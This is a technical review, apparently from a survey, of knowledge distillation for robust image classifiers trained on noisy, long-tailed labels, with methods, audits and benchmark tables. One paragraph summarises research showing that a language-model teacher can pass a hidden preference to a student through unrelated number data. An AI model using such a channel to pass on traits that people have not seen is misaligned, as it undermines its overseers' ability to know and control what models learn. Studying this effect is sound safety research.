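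In the earlier example, the teacher corrects 90 labels and spoils 30 in a sample of 500. If 200 of the labels were wrong to begin with, $a$ is 90/200 = 0.45 and $b$ is 30/300 = 0.10. The error rate falls from 40% to 28% in the first round, then to 23%, and settles near 18%. But 25 of the 30 spoiled labels came from a tail class with 40 images in the sample. If 10 of those 40 labels were wrong at the start and the teacher corrected 2 of them, the tail class's error rate rises from 25% to 82.5% in the first round and stays near 81%.

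Results are likely to be worse than the formula predicts because the teacher corrects the easy mistakes first. The wrong labels that remain are those that match the teacher's predictions, so $a$ shrinks with every round.

One remedy is to train two networks that correct each other. Zhang, Han and colleagues fed labelled images to two networks in different orders and trained them to agree on the unlabelled ones. This produced better pseudo-labels than self-training, but the networks gradually became nearly identical and could no longer correct each other. Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore propose robust co-training, which keeps the networks different by training each on adversarial examples made against the other.

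OAT stops using a replacement label when the teacher's confidence drops, but this is a weaker safeguard because training on the replacement label tends to raise that confidence.

The warning sign is that the teacher's predictions increasingly match its own labels while its accuracy on verified images does not improve. A practitioner can keep a verified sample out of training, count after each round how many wrong labels were corrected and how many correct labels were made wrong, and stop changing the labels of any class with more new errors than corrections.

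### Classes on which the teacher is weak

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, tested whether distillation helps every class, using ordinary training, correct labels, and teachers and students with the same architecture. The table shows how many percentage points distillation changes the student's accuracy by, compared with training on the labels alone. The long-tailed datasets have an imbalance ratio of 100.

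| Dataset | Average | Weakest classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | +0.42 | −2.60 (ten classes) |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.55 | +0.90 (one class) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 (one class) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | +1.92 | +4.40 (one class) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | +2.17 | −1.46 (ten classes) |

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the ten weakest classes fell from 2.33% to 0.87%. Rarity alone does not explain this drop, because on long-tailed CIFAR-10, accuracy on the weakest class rose by more than the average. A teacher can learn some classes from only a few examples and then give the student useful labels for them.

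Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to the teacher's confident mistakes. They sorted the classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and measured its margin on test images, which is the probability it gave the true class minus the highest probability it gave any wrong class. The average margin was negative in five of the ten groups, and in those groups the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. The problem would not have been visible on training images, since a large teacher classifies nearly all of them correctly.

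Their remedy, AdaAlpha, gives each class its own weight on the teacher's soft labels and leaves the rest of the weight to the given labels. For class $y$ among $L$ classes, the weight is

$$\alpha_y=\max\Big(0,\;\bar p_y-\frac{1-\bar p_y}{L-1}\Big)$$

where $\bar p_y$ is the teacher's average probability for the true class on held-out images of class $y$. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, AdaAlpha raised average accuracy from 45.39% to 48.57% and accuracy on the ten weakest classes from 0.87% to 4.20%. It did not help everywhere. On long-tailed ImageNet, the hundred weakest classes stayed at 1.1%, below the 1.39% that the student reached without a teacher.

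The weight reaches zero only when $\bar p_y$ falls to $1/L$, the level of random guessing, although Lukasik and colleagues say it drops to zero when the teacher is wrong on average. With 100 classes, a teacher that assigns probability 0.3 to the true class and 0.6 to a single wrong class still gets a weight of 0.29.

AdaAlpha also depends on the given labels being reliable for classes where the teacher is weak. With noisy data, those labels may be wrong too, and the weight then moves the student from the teacher's errors to the errors in the labels. The held-out images need verified labels, and tail classes have few images to hold out. Lukasik and colleagues held out 20 images per class, or half the class if it had 40 or fewer.

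### Uneven robustness across classes

Adversarial distillation has a similar problem, even when classes are equal in size and labels are correct. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (Yue, Mou et al., 2023) compared a large robust teacher with its ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. With ARD, the student kept 93% of the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack on cars but only 73% on cats, the teacher's weakest class. Larger students were more evenly robust across classes, so part of the loss comes from the student's limited capacity rather than from errors in the teacher's outputs.

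Fair-ARD gives difficult classes more weight in the student's loss. It measures difficulty by the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify an image. If images in class $i$ need $\kappa_i$ steps on average, the class's weight is proportional to $1/\kappa_i^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ.

Another approach is to change how sharp the teacher's labels are. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, first tried this without a teacher, by smoothing labels in PGD training. With the same smoothing of 0.2 for all classes, the two weakest classes had 24.2% and 30.9% robust accuracy. Reducing the smoothing to 0.05 for hard classes and raising it to 0.35 for easy ones increased these to 30.2% and 39.1%, and the average hardly changed.

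The ABSLD method does the same with the teacher's temperatures. After each epoch, it lowers the temperature for classes on which the student's loss is above average, which sharpens their soft labels, and raises it for the other classes. The table compares ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Tested by | Method | Average | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | ARD | 49.05 | 16.90 |
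| Yue and colleagues | Fair-ARD | 49.13 | 29.20 |
| Yue and colleagues | RSLAD | 51.18 | 20.90 |
| Yue and colleagues | Fair-RSLAD | 51.23 | 25.10 |
| Zhao, Duan and colleagues | RSLAD | 51.25 | 25.50 |
| Zhao, Duan and colleagues | Fair-ARD | 47.97 | 25.10 |
| Zhao, Duan and colleagues | ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.00 |

Class weights raised accuracy on the weakest class by 12 points with ARD and 4 points with RSLAD, without lowering the average. ABSLD raised it by 5.5 points over RSLAD but lowered the average by 1 point. The two groups' results are hard to compare because RSLAD's accuracy on the weakest class differs by almost 5 points between them. Zhao, Duan and colleagues chose checkpoints partly by accuracy on the weakest class, which raises every method's score on that measure. ABSLD's lead over Fair-ARD's own best figure, 31.0% against 29.2%, is also within the sampling error for a class with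 1,000 test images.

Both methods can backfire when labels are wrong. Fair-ARD would treat a badly labelled class as a difficult one, because a mislabelled image that the network classifies correctly counts as misclassified after zero attack steps. If a class averages 8 steps and 30% of its labels are wrong in this way, the average falls to 5.6 and, with $\beta=1$, the class's weight before normalisation rises by 43%.

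ABSLD would amplify the teacher's mistakes. Its theory assumes that the teacher's predictions are correct. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), an extended version that lets temperatures fall to 0.5, makes the same assumption. If the teacher gives a picture of a dog 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and a little for every other class, a temperature of 0.5 raises "cat" to 0.80 and lowers "dog" to 0.20. Before using either method on noisy data, a practitioner should check on images with verified labels that the weak class really is difficult and that the teacher is usually right about it.

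A student's robustness on a class can also depend on which other class the attack targets. *FERD* (2025), which distils robustness using generated images instead of the original data, found that a student resisted most attacks on images of one class but was easily fooled by attacks targeting one particular other class. Average robustness per class can hide this weakness.

The student's loss can correct some of the teacher's bias. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022), students trained with losses that emphasise weak classes balanced average and weakest-class accuracy better than even larger teachers did. "Robust" in that paper refers to performance on the weakest class, not resistance to attacks.

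### Spurious cues, weakness to attack and hidden traits

A teacher's probabilities also reflect how it reaches its answers. If it recognises deer mainly by the grass behind them, it will give "deer" some probability for other animals on grass, and the student can learn the same shortcut. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary distillation led students to rely on similar parts of an image to their teachers. Teachers that were less sensitive to colour changes also made their students less sensitive to them. Attacks designed to fool the teacher fooled its student more often than they fooled a network trained without the teacher.

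Adversarial training limits the vulnerability to attack that a student inherits from its teacher, because it searches for the student's own weak points at every step. Distillation on unmodified images lacks this protection. To check for inherited vulnerability, a practitioner can generate attacks against the teacher and against an unrelated network of similar accuracy, then run both sets on the student. If the attacks generated against the teacher succeed much more often, the student shares the teacher's fragile features. It would then be worth testing OAT without its feature-copying term.

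Adversarial training gives no comparable protection against spurious cues, because an attack limited to 8/255 is too small to replace a background. Checking accuracy by class can also miss such cues. Lukasik and colleagues tested distillation on a different kind of model, random forests that predicted people's income. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 2.4 points for Black women and 5.9 points for Asian men. For images, the equivalent check is to compare accuracy across backgrounds, cameras or sources within each class.

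*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model can pass a preference to a student through data that never mentions it. In one example, a teacher given a liking for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same underlying model and generally disappeared when they did not.

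A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both networks start with the same weights and the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

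$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

For any input, the student's weights never move against the direction of the teacher's weight change. This argument requires both networks to start from the same weights, because otherwise $J\Delta_T$ does not describe the difference between their outputs.

These experiments concern other settings, mainly language models, and nobody has shown that a hidden trait reaches an adversarially trained image classifier through corrected labels. Still, the two networks can easily meet the condition by accident, for example if both start from the same public pretrained weights. If both train from scratch, giving them different starting weights takes no extra work.

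### Students that outperform noisy teachers

Some students are more accurate than the labels they learn from. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness with Noisy Collaboration in Knowledge Distillation*, Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2019) trained a teacher on CIFAR-10 with randomly corrupted labels. They then trained a smaller student, giving 90% of the weight to the teacher's soft labels and 10% to the corrupted labels. The table shows clean accuracy.

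| Corrupted labels | Teacher | Small network alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.61 | 90.51 | 92.56 |
| 25% | 78.94 | 76.07 | 85.32 |
| 50% | 55.53 | 56.61 | 67.97 |

At 50% label corruption, the student outperformed its teacher by more than 12 points with a third as many parameters. The errors were random, so this result agrees with the theory of self-distillation.

Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, found a similar effect with a teacher's own errors. A large language model, given 50 human-labelled examples, marked the grammatical structure of sentences and scored 74.51 out of 100. A student about 800 times smaller trained on its labels and scored 77.21. The student fitted the teacher's more accurate labels first, and partway through training, its predictions were better than some of the labels it had yet to learn.

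Zhao used this to filter the teacher's labels. The method keeps the labels that the student has fitted best, trains a second network on them, and uses that network to relabel the rest. This raised the score to 78.64. Discarding the rest instead of relabelling them gave 78.13, so most of the gain came from the filtering.

These results do not carry over fully to a robust student. Neither study used adversarial training, and adversarial training weakens a network's ability to correct its own labels. Zhao's student also had far more sentences than its teacher had examples, and the effect grew with that difference. In image tests by Uesato and colleagues, networks copied nearly all of a teacher's additional errors. Filtering examples by how fast the student learns them is also risky for tail classes, because networks learn rare patterns late even when the labels are correct.

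### A corrupted teacher that seems to improve robustness

Arani and colleagues also report that a teacher trained on deliberately corrupted labels makes its student more robust. They flipped half of the correct CIFAR-10 labels at random, with new flips in every batch. This teacher's student had 11.41% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 0.15% for the student of a teacher trained on the correct labels. Neither student went through adversarial training.

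The figures for shorter attacks cast doubt on the result.

| Training | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of an uncorrupted teacher | 3.16 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Small network alone, half the labels flipped | 13.50 | 8.08 | 5.62 |
| Student of the corrupted teacher | 22.10 | 15.40 | 11.41 |

Accuracy halved between 10 and 20 attack steps and would probably keep falling in a longer attack. The attack was also crude, because its step size of 0.03 let a single step change a colour value by almost the full limit of 0.031. Arani and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and they counted only images that the student classified correctly before the attack, which raises the figures slightly.

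Corrupted labels make a network less confident, which can weaken an attack without making the network harder to fool. Even if the 11% reflects real robustness, it is far below the 48% that ordinary PGD training reaches under AutoAttack with a larger network. The flipped labels also changed in every batch, as in NoiLIn, whereas an annotator's mistakes stay the same. The experiment therefore gives no reason to leave wrong labels in a teacher's training data.

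### Auditing what the student has inherited

An audit has to determine which of the student's errors came from the teacher and which any network would make. This requires two sets of images with verified labels, one from the training data to check the labels used there, and one that neither model has trained on to compare their predictions.

1. **Sample by class and disagreement.** Divide the training images in each given class into those on which the teacher's top class matches the given label and those on which it does not. Draw a random sample from both groups, and check very small classes in full.
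2. **Relabel by hand.** Hide the given label and the teacher's label from the annotators.
3. **Scale up the counts.** If a group has $N_h$ images and the annotators checked $n_h$ of them, each checked image stands for $N_h/n_h$ images. Without this step, the extra disagreements in the sample would inflate the error rate.
4. **Train a control.** Use the student's architecture and adversarial training on the given labels, without the teacher.
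5. **Compare confusion matrices.** On the verified images held out of training, record how often the teacher, the student and the control predict each class for each true class. Repeat this for the student and the control under attack.

Suppose 1,000 images are labeled "truck", and the teacher agrees with that label on 900 of them. The annotators check 50 images from each group. Where the teacher agrees, they find 2 wrong labels, which scales to about 36 of the 900 images. Where it disagrees, the teacher is right on 30 images, the given label on 15, and neither on 5. The given label is therefore wrong on 35 of these 50 images and the teacher on 20, which scales to about 70 and 40 of the 100 images. In total, the given labels are wrong on about 36 + 70 = 106 images and the teacher's on about 36 + 40 = 76.

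The teacher is an improvement here, but nearly half of its errors are in the group where its top class matches the given label, so checking only disagreements would miss them. The estimate for this group is also the least certain, because 2 errors in 50 checks are consistent with a true error rate from 0.5% to 14%. Finding 8 errors in 200 checks would narrow the range to about 2% to 8%, so most of the extra checks should go to this larger group.

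The confusion matrices show which mistakes match in frequency, but not whether the models make them on the same images. A copying rate measures this directly:

$$\text{copying rate}=\frac{\text{images on which the student repeats the teacher's wrong class}}{\text{images that the teacher misclassifies}}$$

If the teacher misclassifies 200 held-out images and the student repeats 130 of those mistakes, the copying rate is 65%. If a control student trained without the teacher repeats 50 of the same mistakes, hard images or errors in the given labels could explain 25 percentage points of that rate, and the teacher is the likely source of the other 40.

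Comparing individual cells across the matrices then suggests what to repair. If the teacher misclassifies 12% of trucks as automobiles, the student 11% and the control 3%, the truck labels need correcting before the student trains again. If all three have a similar rate, the likelier causes are a resemblance between the classes or an error already in the given labels, and checking the relabelled sample can distinguish between them. If only the student has a high rate, its class counts or loss weights are the first things to check. A confusion that appears only under attack is unlikely to come from wrong labels, and giving the affected class more weight in the student's loss is a better remedy than relabelling it.

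## Testing the finished student, and what the published results show

A fair test of the student needs labels that neither the original annotators nor the teacher supplied. The following procedure suits most image classifiers.

1. **Set images aside first.** Split off a validation set and a test set before any oversampling or relabelling. Have people verify every label, and include equal numbers from each class if possible.
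2. **Choose the checkpoint on the validation set**, using a quick PGD attack after each epoch.
3. **Test two checkpoints**, the chosen one and the last, for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack.
4. **Report every class separately**, as well as the average and the weakest class.
5. **Check that the network is not merely hiding its gradients.**
6. **Repeat the training** with at least three random seeds.
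7. **Train comparison students** that each lack one part of the teacher's help.

### Test labels and sample size

Wrong test labels can make the worse student score higher. If annotators mislabelled 10% of the test images, a perfect student scores 90%, while a student that repeats all their mistakes scores 100%.

The precision of each class's measured accuracy depends on how many test images the class has. If a student classifies a share $p$ of a class's $n$ test images correctly, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 40% accuracy, 100 images give $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/100}=0.049$, or 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. With 1,000 images, as in each class of the CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error at the same accuracy is 1.5 points. For rare classes, collecting new test images is better than taking them from the training set.

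Testing two students on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, of 100 tail images, 18 fool only the second student and 8 fool only the first. The first student is then 10 points ahead, with a standard error of 5.0 points. Testing each student on a separate set of 100 images would give a standard error of almost 7 points.

The weakest class's accuracy needs extra caution because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If all ten classes had a true accuracy of 40% and 100 test images each, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 32%. With many classes, the average accuracy of the weakest tenth is steadier than the single lowest score.

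Methods with similar average accuracy can still differ widely on the weakest class. In the ResNet-18 tests of *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, PGD training averaged 46.44% under AutoAttack and TRADES averaged 48.17%, but on the weakest class they scored 16.8% and 25.9%.

### Strong attacks and hidden gradients

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square changes random patches without using gradients.

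PGD alone overstates robustness. Li and colleagues tested OAT's student, trained on correctly labelled, balanced CIFAR-10, with several attacks.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.73 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 52.33 |
| 100 steps with a different loss (CW) | 50.36 |
| AutoAttack | 48.49 |

Eighty more steps of the same attack lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but AutoAttack lowered it by almost 4 more points. The gap was wider in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), where one method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Running a reduced version of AutoAttack matters less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, which made scores about 0.5 points too high.

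A network hides its gradients when adversarial examples exist but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. There are three common warning signs:

- Square succeeds on many images that the gradient-based attacks failed to change.
- Attacks made against another network fool the student more often than attacks made against the student itself.
- Robust accuracy stays well above zero when the attack limit rises far beyond 8/255.

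*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applied the first check and found that FAB and Square added nothing to the two PGD attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates the search for hidden gradients and detected 11 of 12 known cases. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for its detection rate starts at 64%.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, especially in networks with unusual components. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, therefore lists the lowest known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. MeanSparse, a leading entry, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Another entry, which contains a differential equation solver, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. AutoAttack is probably adequate for OAT's student, which is an ordinary ResNet-18 once the user drops the logit adjustment at test time.

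### Why one run is not enough

Some training methods fail at random, so a single run can make them look much better or worse than they are. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* studied fast adversarial training, which uses an attack that needs less computation than PGD. In about half of the runs with the base method, the model suddenly lost its robustness. With a safeguard added, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points.

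Clean accuracy does not reveal such a collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, networks trained on a simple one-step attack had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Results also vary with the choice of training images. *Taming the Long Tail* drew each imbalanced dataset three times. The standard deviation of overall robust accuracy was usually below 1 point on CIFAR-10 but reached 2.6 points for one method on a 20-class subset of TinyImageNet. An experiment with artificial label noise should also redraw the wrong labels for each seed.

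### Comparisons that isolate the teacher's effect

A student trained with a teacher may do better because its labels are more accurate, because they are soft, or because its class counts are right. Separating these causes requires training at least five students with the same architecture, augmentation, training length and logit adjustment.

| Student | Labels | Class counts |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Given | Given |
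| Corrected counts only | Given | Teacher's |
| Hard teacher labels | Teacher's top class | Teacher's |
| Soft teacher labels | Top class in the attack, soft label in the loss | Teacher's |
| True labels | Verified | Verified |

Replacing the given labels with hard teacher labels, while keeping the teacher's class counts, measures the effect of relabelling, and then replacing the hard labels with soft ones measures the effect of softness. Correcting only the counts may make the student worse, because logit adjustment works properly only when the counts match the labels. Training a sixth student with the teacher's labels and the given counts would measure how much the corrected counts help once the labels are right.

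A student trained on soft labels can outperform the student trained on true labels, which is meant as an upper bound, because soft labels can reduce robust overfitting. On balanced CIFAR-10, OAT reached 48.57% robust accuracy with 60% symmetric noise, while PGD training reached 47.83% with correct labels. A fairer bound is the same teacher-student method trained on correct labels, which gave 48.49% for OAT. By that standard, the symmetric noise did not reduce OAT's robust accuracy.

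Comparing the robust student with an ordinary network shows how much robust training lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks. Where a figure for the same or a similar architecture was available, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average. Bunzel lists 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18, about 9.5 points above the 83.49% that OAT's student reaches on correct labels. For flawed data, the best reference is an ordinary network trained on the same corrected labels.

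### OAT on noisy and imbalanced data

Li and colleagues trained students on a version of CIFAR-10 whose given labels had symmetric noise and a long-tailed class distribution. RoBal, which corrects for class size but not for wrong labels, was the most robust of their baselines. Each score column gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the best checkpoint; the first column is for RoBal.

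 The last two columns give robust accuracy at the end of training.

| Ratio | Noise | RoBal | PGD training | OAT | RoBal, last | OAT, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 66.79 / 38.93 | 63.39 / 32.35 | 79.57 / 42.69 | 36.47 | 38.57 |
| 10 | 40% | 55.13 / 37.00 | 48.97 / 28.87 | 80.07 / 42.86 | 35.88 | 39.16 |
| 10 | 60% | 32.14 / 25.20 | 31.42 / 20.97 | 80.72 / 42.84 | 25.20 | 39.66 |
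| 50 | 20% | 56.15 / 31.93 | – | 74.03 / 36.09 | 29.87 | 31.99 |
| 50 | 40% | 47.29 / 30.04 | – | 76.13 / 37.48 | 29.39 | 32.65 |
| 50 | 60% | 28.06 / 22.01 | – | 73.54 / 35.60 | 21.19 | 30.16 |

With an imbalance ratio of 10 and 60% label noise, OAT beats RoBal by 49 points in clean accuracy and 18 points in robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is higher because it classifies two and a half times as many clean images correctly. Only 53% of OAT's correct predictions remain correct under attack, compared with 78% of RoBal's.

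The size of the gain depends heavily on the noise rate. Li and colleagues claim gains of more than 20 points in clean accuracy and 10 points in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust gain over RoBal exceeds 10 points only at 60% symmetric noise. At 20% noise, it is about 4 points at the best checkpoint and 2 points at the last.

The advantage shrinks further when the errors concentrate on similar classes. With an imbalance ratio of 10 and 60% asymmetric noise, OAT reached 69.44% clean and 37.88% robust accuracy, against 65.86% and 33.14% for RoBal. At a ratio of 50, OAT led by only 1.2 points in robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and trailed at the last one, with 21.42% against 24.97%. RoBal also finished ahead on correctly labelled data at that ratio, with 29.17% against 24.60%. A practitioner who cannot choose a good checkpoint may therefore be better off with RoBal when the imbalance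 is severe and the noise is absent or heavily asymmetric.

CIFAR-100 is harder for every method. At an imbalance ratio of 10 with 60% symmetric noise, OAT reached 48.50% clean and 18.83% robust accuracy. Self-adaptive training, the most robust baseline in that setting, reached 17.01% clean and 10.25% robust accuracy.

None of the baselines corrects both label noise and class imbalance. The most informative missing comparison would be to relabel the data with SSR, the method that much of OAT's teacher comes from, and then train a student with RoBal on the corrected labels and class counts. If that student matched OAT's, training the teacher and student side by side would be unnecessary. In the published comparison, RoBal also trained for 80 epochs, following its own recipe, while OAT trained for 200.

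### Real label errors in Clothing1M

Artificial noise is easier to correct than many real errors, so the test on Clothing1M matters despite its small size. Li and colleagues trained on 100,000 images with their original noisy labels, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and limited the attack to 4/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 55.19 | 38.22 | 36.86 |
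| OAT | 56.06 | 39.96 | 38.41 |

OAT gained 0.9 points in clean accuracy and 1.6 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% symmetric noise, it gained 31 points in clean accuracy and 14 under AutoAttack over the same baseline. That noise rate is close to the one usually cited for Clothing1M.

Several things could explain the difference. Annotators confuse similar garments and mislabel blurred or unusual pictures more often, so an image's neighbours may share its wrong label. Low resolution may also hide the details that distinguish one garment from another. Nobody has measured how many labels OAT's teacher corrected on this dataset, so it is unclear whether the teacher failed to correct them or the student failed to benefit.

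The gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues do not state how many test images they used. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 0.7 points, so a gain of 1.6 points would probably be real for these two networks. It is unknown whether the gain would hold with a different random seed. The only baseline is PGD training.

### What the ablation tests

An ablation removes or adds parts of a method to see which ones matter. OAT's main ablation uses CIFAR-10 with correct labels. Its first row covers the teacher and student without the terms linking their features and predictions, and each later row adds a part. The PGD result comes from the paper's main experiments.

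| Classes | Version | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | PGD training, no teacher | 82.92 | 47.83 |
| Balanced | Teacher and student | 82.73 | 48.74 |
| Balanced | + interaction terms | 83.15 | 48.80 |
| Balanced | + logit adjustment | 83.49 | 48.49 |
| Ratio 50 | With interaction terms | 63.10 | 29.96 |
| Ratio 50 | + logit adjustment | 74.46 | 31.33 |

On balanced data, almost all of the robust gain comes from the teacher's soft labels. The interaction terms add 0.06 points, or six of the 10,000 test images. Even if the standard deviation between runs were only 0.20 points, as it was across four runs, confirming a true gain of that size would take about 85 runs of each version. Li and colleagues still call the interaction essential.

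The accompanying text says that logit adjustment harms clean accuracy on balanced data, but the table has it rising from 83.15% to 83.49%.

The labels in this ablation are all correct, so it cannot test the parts of the teacher that repair wrong labels. No experiment removes the replacement rule, the neighbour vote or the contrastive loss, and none compares hard with soft teacher labels. The published results therefore document OAT's total benefit under noise well, but they don't show how much each part contributes to it.

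### Training cost

OAT takes 155 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, including 39 seconds for the teacher, so 200 epochs take 8.6 hours. PGD training takes 110 seconds per epoch, or 6.1 hours for 200 epochs, so OAT takes 41% longer.

OAT probably slows training by a larger factor on imbalanced data, because the teacher trains on an oversampled set while the student does not. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the student trains on about 14,000 images per epoch and the teacher still trains on 50,000. If time is proportional to the number of images, OAT would take about 71 seconds per epoch, 2.3 times as long as PGD training, which would take about 31. Freezing the teacher after a short training run would remove most of the extra time.

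### Weaknesses in OAT's evaluation

Li and colleagues used the test set to choose the "best" checkpoints, which makes every method's score at those checkpoints a little too high, especially for the methods that overfit most. With an imbalance ratio of 10 and 60% symmetric noise, OAT leads RoBal by 17.6 points at the best checkpoints and 14.5 at the last. The main finding still holds, but the smaller leads at low noise rates are less certain.

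Neither the paper nor its supplement reports repeated runs, error bars or accuracy by class. The lack of per-class accuracy is a serious gap in a study of rare classes, because an average robust accuracy of 35.60% over ten classes could come from 0% on one class and about 39.6% on each of the other nine.

All the experiments use ResNet-18 for both the teacher and the student. Lee and Chung found that larger networks can robustly learn many images that ResNet-18 cannot, so a larger student might need a different kind of teacher and different OAT settings.

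The benchmark is also easier than its stated imbalance ratios suggest, because label noise is added before examples are removed to create the imbalance, which leaves the true classes more even. The next table shows OAT's results on CIFAR-10 at a stated ratio of 50, with the true ratio calculated from this procedure.

| Symmetric noise | True ratio | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 74.46 | 31.33 |
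| 20% | 10.8 | 74.03 | 36.09 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 76.13 | 37.48 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 73.54 | 35.60 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 54.68 | 26.56 |

Robust accuracy rises as label noise increases to 40%, probably because the true imbalance shrinks. At 80% noise, the classes are almost equal in size, but only about 2,800 of the 14,000 labels are correct, and accuracy drops sharply.

Li and colleagues' order of steps does not guarantee at least one correctly labelled image in every class, although they say it does. In CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 50, the smallest class has ten images, and at 60% noise the chance that all ten labels are wrong is about 0.6%. Thinning the classes by their true labels first would carry the same risk but keep the intended imbalance.

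### Independent comparisons and current benchmarks

Later studies have done little to test these results, so the evidence for OAT on data with noisy and imbalanced labels comes mainly from its developers' own experiments. In 2024, Yue and colleagues described RoBal as the only earlier work on long-tailed adversarial training. *Taming the Long Tail* compared RoBal, REAT, AT-BSL and TAET in 2026 but left out OAT. Chen and colleagues studied adversarial training with noisy labels but not imbalanced ones.

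RobustBench shows how OAT's student compares with the best robust models when the labels are correct and the classes are balanced. All scores below use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 model | Extra generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, the 2026 leader | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 84.59 | 55.54 |
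| ResNet-18 with stronger augmentation | None | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| OAT's ResNet-18 | None | 83.49 | 48.49 |

The leader's 25-point advantage over OAT comes from a far larger network and a huge number of extra images, so we can infer little from it about the value of a teacher. The fairer comparison is with the ResNet-18 that used only stronger augmentation and is 4 points more robust than OAT's student. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, while OAT has 59.14% and 25.79%.

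These models were all trained on reliable labels, and RobustBench has no track for noisy or imbalanced training data. A new method's accuracy on such data would need to be compared with its accuracy when trained on the same images with correct labels, and with the accuracy of a student of the same size trained with good data augmentation but no teacher.
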